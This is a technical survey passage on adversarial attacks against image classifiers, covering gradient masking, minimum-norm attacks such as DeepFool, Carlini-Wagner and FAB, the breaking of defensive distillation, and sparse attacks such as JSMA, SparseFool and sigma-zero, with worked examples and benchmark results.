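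The five checks can expose gradient masking, but a model that passes all of them may still be masking its gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, focusing on defences that inject random noise into the network.

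Masking can still look convincing, as a recent study shows. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (June 2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a class and receives a reward if the guess is right, and half the time it guesses at random to explore. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 5.00% with ordinary training to 55.77%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.74% to 88.50%.

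The attack had an ℓ2 budget of 7, fourteen times the 0.5 that Croce and Hein used on the same dataset. Surviving such a large budget more than half the time is suspicious, and the gradients explain why it happened. In the ordinary network, successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). In the reward-trained network, the similarity was low and at times about −0.2, so steps partly undid one another. Its gradient was also about a sixth as long as the ordinary network's.

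Zou and colleagues then ran attacks that do not depend on the model's own gradients. Under the Square Attack, the reward-trained network's accuracy was 11.96% and the ordinary one's was 11.6%. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network cut the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%, whereas PGD run directly on the reward-trained network left it at 48.84%. An attacker without access to the model did far better than one with full access, which is the second warning sign. A better gradient attack also removed most of the advantage. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, part of the AutoAttack test suite, accuracy was 16.71% for the reward-trained network and 15.42% for the ordinary one.

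By contrast, a network that combined reward training with adversarial training kept part of its advantage over one with adversarial training alone when the attacker could not use the model's gradients. Under PGD, the combined network's accuracy was 48.63%, against 4.96% for adversarial training alone. The figures were 32.41% and 19.55% under the Square Attack, and 30.88% and 9.53% against perturbations computed on the ordinary network.

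## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack has no budget. Given an input x with correct class y, it tries to find the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model's answer at x + δ not being y and every value of x + δ staying in its valid range

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm.

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the smallest perturbation because the decision boundary is flat. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its boundary consists of many flat pieces. The formula still gives the nearest point on any one piece, but which piece is nearest isn't known in advance, and there are far too many to check. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that the problem is NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers, so no known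 method solves every case in manageable time as networks grow. Exact solvers exist for some networks but require too much computation on large ones. The attacks in this section look for a short perturbation that works, with no guarantee that it is the shortest.

### L-BFGS and the cost of a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues' penalty formula uses a constant c to weigh the perturbation's length against the loss. For each c, they ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients and can keep each pixel in its valid range. The method would find the smallest perturbation exactly if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys. Neural network losses are not convex, so the result is approximate.

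The search still found an adversarial example for every image tested. On MNIST, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel made a linear classifier misclassify every image. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard for people to read, yet left 51% of them correctly classified.

The attack was slow because every new value of c required another full optimisation. On one CIFAR-10 network it took more than 50 seconds per image.

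### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) cut that time to 1.1 seconds by using the linear formula repeatedly. The attack treats the network as linear around the current point, jumps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats the calculation from there until the answer changes, which usually took fewer than three jumps. Because the jumps can end exactly on the boundary, the attack lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it.

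With more than two classes, DeepFool moves toward the class whose linearised boundary is nearest. It computes the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the correct logit and the wrong one by the length of that gap's gradient. Suppose one wrong class trails by 2 and the gap's gradient has length 4, while another trails by 1 with a gradient of length 1. The distances are 0.5 and 1, so DeepFool moves toward the first class, even though it trails by more. Under ℓ∞, it divides by the sum of the absolute gradient entries instead and moves every input value by the same amount, as in the four-weight example.

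DeepFool is greedy, and its jumps can lead to the wrong part of the boundary. Take a model with two input values, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to them:

score = 1 − δ₁ − δ₂²

At the starting point, the score is 1 and its slope is −1 in δ₁ and 0 in δ₂, so DeepFool changes only δ₁. It reaches the boundary at (1, 0), a perturbation of length 1. The point (0.5, 0.71) is also on the boundary, at a distance of only 0.87. DeepFool misses it because δ₂ has little effect near the starting point and a large one further out, which a linear approximation at the starting point doesn't capture.

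Even so, DeepFool's perturbations were small, averaging 0.19% and 0.27% of the image's ℓ2 length on two ImageNet classifiers. FGSM needed perturbations 25 and 13 times as long to fool these classifiers on 90% of the images, but this comparison used ℓ2, where taking the signs of the gradient makes perturbations longer than necessary. Under ℓ∞, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM's perturbations were only two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

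### The Carlini–Wagner attack

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* went back to a penalty but defined it through the logits. For a target class t, the ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(highest other logit − logit of t, 0)

The penalty is zero whenever the logit for t is at least as high as every other logit. Here the constant c multiplies the penalty, whereas Szegedy and colleagues applied it to the length, so a larger c now gives more weight to reaching the target.

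One dimension is enough to see what c does. Suppose that changing a single input value by δ leaves a logit gap of 2 − 4δ, which puts the boundary at δ = 0.5. The attack minimises

δ² + c · max(2 − 4δ, 0)

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2δ − 4c, which is zero at δ = 2c. With c = 0.1, the minimum is at δ = 0.2, where the gap is still 1.2, so the attack fails. With c = 0.25, the minimum is at δ = 0.5, on the boundary. Any larger c gives the same answer, because only δ² is left beyond the boundary, and it increases with δ. Without the max, the penalty would keep falling past the boundary, and c = 1 would give δ = 2, four times as far as necessary.

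In this example, every c from 0.25 upwards is equally good. On a real network, a large c gives worse results because gradient descent starts by following the steepest slope, almost regardless of the perturbation's length, and can end at a distant part of the boundary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were longer. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. The result was within 5% of the best value over all c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

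They chose the logit gap after comparing seven penalties. When the attacker could pick the easiest target class on MNIST, the logit gap gave an average perturbation length of 1.94 and always succeeded. Cross-entropy gave 2.46. A penalty based on how far the target's probability fell short of one half gave 5.01 and failed on 14% of images. A single value of c works poorly for that last penalty. Along the line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. A c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large near the boundary.

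Each pixel must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping pixels after every step can disrupt optimisers that carry over momentum from earlier steps, and clipping them inside the objective creates flat regions with no gradient. The attack avoids both problems by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and letting the optimiser vary w freely. The method of keeping pixels in range matters less than the choice of penalty. With the logit gap as the penalty, clipping after each step gave an average perturbation length of 1.95, almost the same as with tanh.

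Adding a confidence margin κ replaces the zero in the penalty with −κ, so the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ. In the one-dimensional example, κ = 2 moves the solution from δ = 0.5 to δ = 1 if c is at least 0.5.

The ℓ∞ version needs a different distance term because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest pixel change. Gradient descent shrinks that change, another becomes the largest, and the search oscillates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

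Under ℓ2, the attack found much shorter perturbations than DeepFool, averaging 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. Its advantage was smaller under ℓ∞. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM with a search over budgets found slightly smaller perturbations there, at 0.0078 against 0.0092.

The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The comparison of penalties used 20 values of c per image and 10,000 optimisation steps for each value, although 1,000 steps were usually almost as good.

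### Staying close to the original input

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, keeps DeepFool's linear approximation but adds a pull towards the original input. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Linearise the network at the current point and pick the nearest boundary, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the point on that linearised boundary nearest to the current point, and the one nearest to the original input, both within the valid pixel range.
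3. Move to a weighted average of the two, with a weight of at most 10% on the second, and overshoot slightly.
4. If the model's answer there is wrong, record the perturbation and shrink it by 10% before continuing.

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it finds, while FAB continues along the decision boundary to look for one closer to the original input. FAB ends with a short search between its best point and the original input to remove any unnecessary perturbation.

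In the two-value example, FAB's first run also goes to (1, 0). Shrinking the perturbation to (0.9, 0) doesn't help, because the second value still has a slope of zero. Restarting from a random point at half the best distance so far helps. At (0, 0.5), for example, both values have a slope of −1. Without the overshoot, the next two iterations find perturbations of length 0.94 and 0.87, close to the true minimum of 0.866.

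FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it. The logit gap and the size of its gradient grow by the same factor, so their ratio, which is the estimated distance to the decision boundary, stays the same. On one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD with cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by a million brought this down to 12.9%, and a better step size brought it to 2.5%. FAB reached 0.3% without either adjustment.

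Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five ℓ2 budgets for each, average robust accuracy was 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts, 45.1% under Carlini–Wagner and 56.1% under DeepFool. With only 10 restarts, FAB reduced accuracy to 36.4% and took about 20 minutes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with about an hour for Carlini–Wagner. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD did slightly better than FAB under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. FAB needs much more computation when there are many classes because it computes a gradient for each one. A targeted variant avoids this by aiming at one class at a time.

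Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) used a similar idea for their boundary projection attack in *Walking on the Edge*. The attack gets to the boundary quickly, then reduces the perturbation while moving along it. They argue that speed deserves as much attention as perturbation size, because adversarial training has to run an attack repeatedly.

### Growing and shrinking the radius

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced DDN, an attack that removes the search over c. In DDN, the gradient sets only the perturbation's direction. The attack adjusts the length separately, increasing it when the current perturbation fails to fool the model and reducing it after a success.

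In the one-dimensional example again, with the boundary at 0.5, the attack starts with a radius of 0.4 and changes it by 10% at each step. It fails at 0.4, 0.44 and 0.484, then succeeds at 0.532. It shrinks the radius to 0.479 and fails, then grows it to 0.527 and succeeds. It keeps the smallest successful radius, here 0.527. Smaller changes towards the end of the run would bring the result closer to 0.5. On a real network, the attack improves the direction while it adjusts the radius, so one run replaces many. DDN matched the perturbation sizes of the best earlier attacks in as few as 100 iterations.

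Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) applies the same principle under all four norms. It shrinks the radius towards the length of the best perturbation found so far after a success, and expands it otherwise. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) added this rule to Auto-PGD, which normally works within a fixed budget. Their version, APGDmin, uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, starts with that radius, and scales its step size as the radius changes.

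### A boundary close by in many directions

Unlike fixed-budget attacks, which exploit the slope of the loss, minimum-norm attacks exploit the position of the decision boundary, which lies very close to most inputs in at least one direction. The average distance of 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner found on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.003, which is less than one step (0.004) on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

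The boundaries with other classes are also close. When the attack had to reach a randomly chosen class, the average distance was 0.33. For the hardest of the nine wrong classes it was 0.51, still little more than two brightness steps per value. On ImageNet the distances were 0.32 when any wrong class counted, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the hardest of 100 sampled classes.

### A distance that can only be too large

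If an attack finds a successful perturbation of length 0.5, the true minimum is 0.5 or less. Every minimum-norm attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and a poor attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

The error can be large. In Croce and Hein's ℓ2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was in one case 65 percentage points higher under Carlini–Wagner than under the strongest attack. The largest gap for DeepFool was 91 points.

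A loose bound can also distort comparisons between models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. The training looked much more effective when they measured robustness with FGSM than with DeepFool. The FGSM measurements also did not show that the network had become less robust after the first pass.

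Because extra computation can only lower a model's curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, Scionis and colleagues suggest first testing a new defence with little computation. If its curve already lies below an established defence's curve from the full test, the tester can stop, because the new defence would also do worse in the full test. The established defence may still not be the more robust of the two, since a stronger attack might lower its curve.

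### Examples that barely cross

The shortest perturbation ends right at the boundary, so a small further change can push the input back. If the boundary is flat nearby, symmetric random noise returns the input to the correct side about half the time. Saving the image can also undo the attack, because image files store brightness as whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner found perturbations so small that this rounding undid some of them, and they restored those attacks by adjusting one pixel at a time. Earlier researchers had largely ignored rounding, which rarely affects attacks that make larger changes, such as FGSM with a budget of 0.1.

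A second model's boundary is also unlikely to be in exactly the same place. Suppose a second classifier has the same four weights as the earlier example but a constant 0.1 higher. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation brings the first classifier's score to 0 and the second's to 0.1, so the second still answers correctly. Making the perturbation slightly more than 5% longer fools both.

Szegedy and colleagues observed the same effect on MNIST with three networks, one of them trained on a separate half of the training data. Minimal perturbations computed on one network fooled the others between 5% and 26% of the time. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the rates rose to between 22% and 98%. Random noise of the larger size caused errors on less than 3% of the images.

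Raising the margin κ is a more controlled way to push an example past the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. As κ increased from 0 to 20, the share of perturbations that also fooled the other model rose steadily to nearly 100%. So although a minimum-norm attack with κ = 0 is good for measuring distance to the boundary, it is a poor way to produce examples meant to fool an unknown model.

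### Defensive distillation

The best-known early success of minimum-norm attacks was against defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed as a way to protect any ordinary feed-forward network. It adapts a technique for compressing a large network into a smaller one, and has four steps:

1. Train a network, dividing its logits by a constant T, the "temperature", before turning them into probabilities.
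2. Run this network on the training data, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities for every class.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities instead of the original labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

Learning from graded probabilities was meant to stop the network from overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie. Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own saliency attack, JSMA, and reported that the attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

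Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with T = 100. Their three attacks, for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, succeeded on every image. When they repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, JSMA's success rate again dropped sharply as T rose, but the average distance found by their ℓ2 attack had almost no correlation with T (−0.05).

Both sets of results were correct, and the size of the logits explains them. In a two-class network at temperature 1, a logit gap of 5 gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%. During training at temperature 100, the same probability requires a gap of 500. The gap stays at 500 when the temperature goes back to 1, so the wrong class's probability rounds to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

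The version of JSMA used against defensive distillation ranked pixels by their effect on the probabilities. It failed because nearly all of those effects had become zero, which is a case of gradient masking. L-BFGS and DeepFool failed for the same reason. L-BFGS worked again once Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T or replaced its loss with the logit gap.

Their own attack depends only on differences between logits, so the vanishing probabilities don't affect it. Larger logits only change which c works, and the search over c finds the new value automatically. If the gap in the one-dimensional example becomes 200 − 400δ, the boundary is still at δ = 0.5, and the smallest successful c drops from 0.25 to 0.0025.

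A version of JSMA that ranks pixels by the logits also failed, not because of vanishing gradients but because it gives every logit the same importance. It rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises another class's logit by 15, even when that class is too unlikely to affect the answer. Larger logits make this flaw worse. FGSM still failed even when the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

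They concluded that distillation adds almost no protection. That slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the average ℓ2 distance to a random target class rose from 0.33 to 0.60, though 0.60 is still a tiny change. On MNIST, the distance rose only from 1.76 to 2.2.

They also broke the defence using perturbations computed on an ordinary network. These fooled the distilled network every time when the margin κ was 40, twice the margin needed for perturbations to transfer between two ordinary networks. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence run the same test, since it works even when a defence blocks gradients completely.

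### Comparing the objectives

Ozbulak and colleagues separated the effect of an attack's loss on its strength from the effect of the search around it by running the losses of L-BFGS, iterated FGSM and Carlini–Wagner in the same simple loop. They ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 1,000 ImageNet examples for each loss. They first multiplied every gradient by the same constant, as earlier comparisons had done, and in a separate experiment rescaled each step so that all the losses added the same total perturbation. The table gives the average number of iterations before the model's answer changed.

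| Loss | Attack that uses it | Same multiplier | Same perturbation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | L-BFGS | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | Iterated FGSM | 80 | 116 |
| Gap between the target's logit and the next highest | Carlini–Wagner | 126 | 95 |
| Target's logit alone | None of the three | 134 | 80 |

With equal multipliers, iterated FGSM was fastest only because taking the sign makes each step larger. When the steps were the same size, cross-entropy was fastest and also needed the least total ℓ2 perturbation.

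Carlini and Wagner found cross-entropy inferior to the logit gap, but they tested it differently. They measured the final length of the perturbation after a full search in which c stayed fixed during each run, which put a loss whose gradient changes greatly along the way at a disadvantage. Ozbulak and colleagues removed that disadvantage by rescaling every step, and they counted iterations only until the answer changed. After that point, cross-entropy's fading gradient held it back, while the logit losses continued to strengthen the wrong answer. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore expect cross-entropy examples to transfer less well and to be easier to undo by blurring.

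Carlini–Wagner is slow because of its repeated searches, which the newer attacks have largely eliminated. The loss is often blamed, but in the experiment it took only about 3% longer to compute than the fastest loss.

### The leading methods in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent attacks adjust the balance between keeping the perturbation small and causing misclassification during a single run. In the 2025 benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, DDN and the ℓ0 attack σ-zero consistently ranked among the best, along with Auto-PGD and PDPGD, which requires less computation. PDPGD is a primal-dual method, so it updates the weight on misclassification (the role played by c) together with the perturbation.

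Scionis and colleagues looked for the best combination of minimum-norm attacks under a limited number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. Each attack could use at most 1,000 queries, or 500 steps, per run, compared with up to 200,000 steps for the full Carlini–Wagner search described above.

Under ℓ2, the procedure selected PDGD, a close relative of PDPGD; Alma, which also adapts its penalty as it runs; and APGDmin. Under ℓ∞, it selected mostly APGDmin, with one run of FMN and, when more queries were available, PDPGD. It never selected DDN for ℓ2, although DDN was available. DDN could still be a strong attack on its own, because the procedure favors attacks that succeed where those already selected fail.

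They compared these combinations with AutoAttack, the standard test suite, on 13 defences that had not been used to select them. Under ℓ2, the minimum-norm attacks used 4,000 queries per image and did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 defences at its usual perturbation budget. AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries on these models and tested only that budget, while the minimum-norm attacks produced the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

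They had no such lead under ℓ∞. Even with 12,000 queries, they matched or beat AutoAttack at its usual budget on only 5 of the 13 defences, although the average difference was 0.2 percentage points. Over the whole ℓ∞ curve, they did at least as well on 10 of the 13. A minimum-norm attack is therefore the better choice under ℓ2, and under ℓ∞ when the tester wants the full curve. For a single ℓ∞ budget, a good fixed-budget attack is slightly stronger.

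All the attacks in these combinations need the model's gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks do not accurately evaluate defences that hide gradients or contain steps with no usable derivative.

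## Attacks on the most influential input features

Influential-feature attacks change a few input values a lot, whereas most of the attacks described so far change nearly every pixel slightly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known one, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA).

### The saliency map attack

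JSMA is a targeted attack, so the attacker first picks a wrong class t. It then computes the Jacobian, a table with the derivative of every logit with respect to every input value. For an MNIST classifier with ten classes and 784 pixels, the table has 7,840 entries. JSMA reduces it to two numbers for each input value i:

- aᵢ, the derivative of the target's logit
- bᵢ, the sum of the derivatives of all the other logits

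The saliency of the input value is

S(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise.

The two sign conditions require that raising the value helps the target class and, on balance, hurts the others. Here is a case with three inputs:

| Input | Target's derivative (a) | Sum for the other classes (b) | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.18 |
| Third | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

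JSMA raises the first input. The third input fails both conditions, but lowering it would help the attacker. A second map, with both signs reversed, identifies inputs to lower. It gives the third input a saliency of 0.08 and the other two zero.

Papernot and colleagues used logits because the conversion to probabilities produces extreme derivatives. (The version of JSMA that defensive distillation appeared to stop used probabilities.)

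In practice, few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA searches over pairs and applies the formula to the pair's summed derivatives. Suppose one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a saliency of 26.55.

In each round, the attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search and recomputes the Jacobian. It never undoes a change. It stops when the model outputs the target class, when it reaches a limit on changed pixels, or when no pixels are left to search.

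On MNIST, the attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, in up to 56 rounds of two pixels each. Papernot and colleagues attacked 30,000 digits, aiming each at all nine wrong classes. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. Each took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

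Each change is easy to see because it turns a pixel fully white, but people could still read the digits. Participants in an online study named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly and about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels changed. Above that level, they named 71% correctly.

### Better and faster saliency maps

JSMA searches every pair of input values in each round. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and about 11 billion pairs. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) compared a new sparse attack with JSMA but left JSMA out of the ImageNet tests because of the computation this search requires.

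*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) introduced two of the first variants of the attack. One is untargeted, and the other, the "maximal" version, considers every target class and both increases and decreases in feature values before picking a pair of features to change.

*Probabilistic Jacobian-Based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) corrected the flaw that made JSMA fail on distilled networks even when it used logits. The sum b weights every other class equally, however unlikely that class is. Weighted JSMA instead multiplies each class's derivative by that class's current probability. The weights come from differentiating the logarithm of the target class's probability, which gives an expression containing this weighted sum.

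In the earlier example, a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and an unlikely third class's by 15. If it also lowers the current class's logit by 1, the original sum is −1 + 15 = 14, so the pixel gets a saliency of zero. If the current class has a probability of 0.99 and the third class 0.001, the weighted sum is −0.99 + 0.015 = −0.975, and the saliency is 10 × 0.975 = 9.75.

A second variant, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies the derivatives by how much each pixel's value can still increase. A pixel that is already nearly white therefore gets a low score, even if its derivative is large.

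Both variants succeeded more often than JSMA within the same limit of 56 rounds:

| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: values changed | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so those for the variants include images on which JSMA failed. Even so, the variants changed fewer values on average. JSMA's success rate on MNIST is lower here than in the original paper because the network was more accurate. On a less accurate network, JSMA reached 96.7%.

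The variants also needed fewer rounds, which made them 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as JSMA on MNIST. But they still compare all pairs of input features, and Combey and colleagues acknowledge that the variants don't scale to large inputs.

*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) removes the pair search and replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients. One mainly pushes the current class down, and the other mainly pushes all the alternatives up. The attack rescales and adds them to get one score per input value, then changes the highest-scoring pixels one at a time. It also tries steering the first gradient towards a few likely wrong classes, 10 on CIFAR and 32 on ImageNet.

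FastJSMA's formulation approximates JSMA's, although the paper at one point calls the two mathematically equivalent. JSMA multiplies its two terms and sets the score to zero if either has the wrong sign, while FastJSMA adds them, so one strong term can make up for a weak or harmful one.

In practice, the approximation has little effect on the attack's success rate. When allowed to change eight pixels per CIFAR-10 image, FastJSMA fooled a ResNet-18 on 43.98% of images, compared with 43.79% for untargeted JSMA and 51.56% for weighted JSMA. It took 0.34 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.8 for JSMA and 8.6 for weighted JSMA. On CIFAR-100 it was 81 times as fast as JSMA, and weighted JSMA again had the highest success rate, at 49.78% against 45.30%. On ImageNet, FastJSMA fooled the model on 54.89% of images by changing 196 pixels, taking about 8 milliseconds per image. The other two attacks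 ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

### Other ways to change only a few values

#### One pixel, by trial and error

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attack that changes only one pixel, the sparsest change possible. The attack starts with 400 random candidates, each a pixel position and a new colour. It then uses differential evolution, which creates new candidates by combining existing ones. Each new candidate replaces its predecessor if it brings the model closer to a wrong answer. The search runs for up to 100 generations and needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients.

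The paper's best-known success rates, 64% to 73% on three networks, come from a version of CIFAR-10 hosted by the competition site Kaggle. Many of its images are blurred or rotated, or have stray bad pixels. The test also included images that the networks already misclassified, with the networks' own answers used as the labels. On correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, the success rates were 23% to 35%. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 16% of the 150 images tested.

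One-pixel attacks are compatible with the linear explanation of adversarial examples, in which many tiny changes add up, although Su and colleagues suggest that their result weakens it because changing one pixel is sometimes enough. Their attack moved each colour channel of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 158 steps on the 255-step scale. A linear model with one large weight would respond to such a change, as the four-weight classifier did when its first input value moved by 0.5. The one-pixel attack also failed on most of the original CIFAR-10 images, while FGSM, which changes every pixel, fooled the same kinds of network more than 90% of the time.

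#### SparseFool

SparseFool, the attack that Modas and colleagues compared with JSMA, replaces the ℓ0 count with the ℓ1 norm, which is easier to minimise and also favours perturbations with few changed values. It works as follows:

1. Run DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary.
2. Treat the boundary as flat there, and compute a weight for each input value from the gradient.
3. Change the value with the largest weight until the input reaches the flat boundary or the value reaches its limit. If it reaches its limit first, move on to the next largest weight.
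4. If the model's answer hasn't changed, repeat from the new point.

The attacker in the four-weight example applied step 3 when no value could move by more than 0.3. An attack has to respect such limits during the search. A plain ℓ1 version of DeepFool fooled an ImageNet network almost every time while changing 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values fell outside the valid brightness range. After Modas and colleagues clipped those values to that range, the attack worked on only 13% of images.

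SparseFool changed 2.9 times fewer pixels than JSMA on MNIST and was 4.7 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, it changed 2.4 times fewer pixels and was 15.5 times as fast. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that on ImageNet, SparseFool changed 0.21% of the pixels on average and took seven seconds per image. The one-pixel method, extended to more pixels when one wasn't enough, found sparser perturbations than SparseFool on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST, SparseFool found perturbations that were 5.5 times sparser and was more than a thousand times as fast.

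#### σ-zero

Gradient descent can't minimise the ℓ0 count directly. The count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient gives no direction. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth stand-in to which each change δᵢ contributes

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. σ-zero minimises the sum of these values, divided by the number of input values, plus a penalty based on the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. Once the model answers wrongly, the penalty disappears and the attack only has to reduce the count. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner attack, σ-zero doesn't need to search for a constant c.

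Minimizing the smooth count alone leaves tiny changes all over the image, so after every step σ-zero resets any change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the model misclassifies the image and falls while the model classifies it correctly. The attack can change a reset value again in a later step if the gradient for that value is large enough.

On a robustly trained CIFAR-10 model, σ-zero changed a median of 11 of an image's 3,072 values, compared with 26 for FMN. The closest competitor, the Brendel–Bethge attack, changed 16 when it started from an already misclassified image, and took six times as long. On an ordinary ImageNet network, σ-zero changed a median of 5 values and took about a second, while Brendel–Bethge changed 7 and took almost four minutes. These medians make the models look somewhat more fragile than they are, because an image the model already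 misclassifies counts as needing no changes.

SparseFool did badly in the same tests. On the same CIFAR-10 model, it succeeded on 56% of images, and its median perturbation changed all 3,072 values. This model had undergone adversarial training and the attack ran with default settings, so these results don't contradict SparseFool's earlier ones on ordinary networks. They show that a sparse attack's results on one kind of model may not hold on another.

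### Where greedy ranking falls short

JSMA ranks input values by their derivatives at the current point, then moves the highest-ranked ones to their limit. The derivatives may not predict the effect of such a large change well, and JSMA can't detect when two values matter only in combination.

Suppose three input values a, b and c start at 0 and can rise to 1, and the correct logit leads the target's by

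3 − 2a − 4bc.

Raising b and c to 1 reduces the lead to −1, so two changes are enough. But at the start, only a has a nonzero derivative. The one-value version of JSMA raises a, which leaves a lead of 1, and then stops because the derivatives for b and c are still zero. The pair version doesn't help much, because it adds the two derivatives without testing the effect of changing both values together. It raises a together with b or c, which again leaves a lead of 1. The derivative for the remaining value is then nonzero, so the attack raises that value too. It changes at least three values and never restores a.

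The other methods avoid parts of this problem. The one-pixel search tests the actual effect of each candidate, however large the change. SparseFool recomputes the boundary's position and slope after each attempt, though it also ranks by weight and could miss the combination of b and c. σ-zero can drop a value that has become unnecessary. The ℓ0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack starts from a perturbation of many pixels and removes those with the least effect.

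In Combey and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner version changed 25 values on average, compared with 37 to 39 for the improved saliency attacks and 46 for JSMA. But it took about an hour and a half to produce nine adversarial examples from one image, while weighted or Taylor JSMA took 100 seconds. On a set of traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success, the difference in values changed was smaller. The maximal version of weighted JSMA changed 15.5 values and Carlini–Wagner 13.6, but weighted JSMA succeeded slightly more often and was about 40 times as fast.

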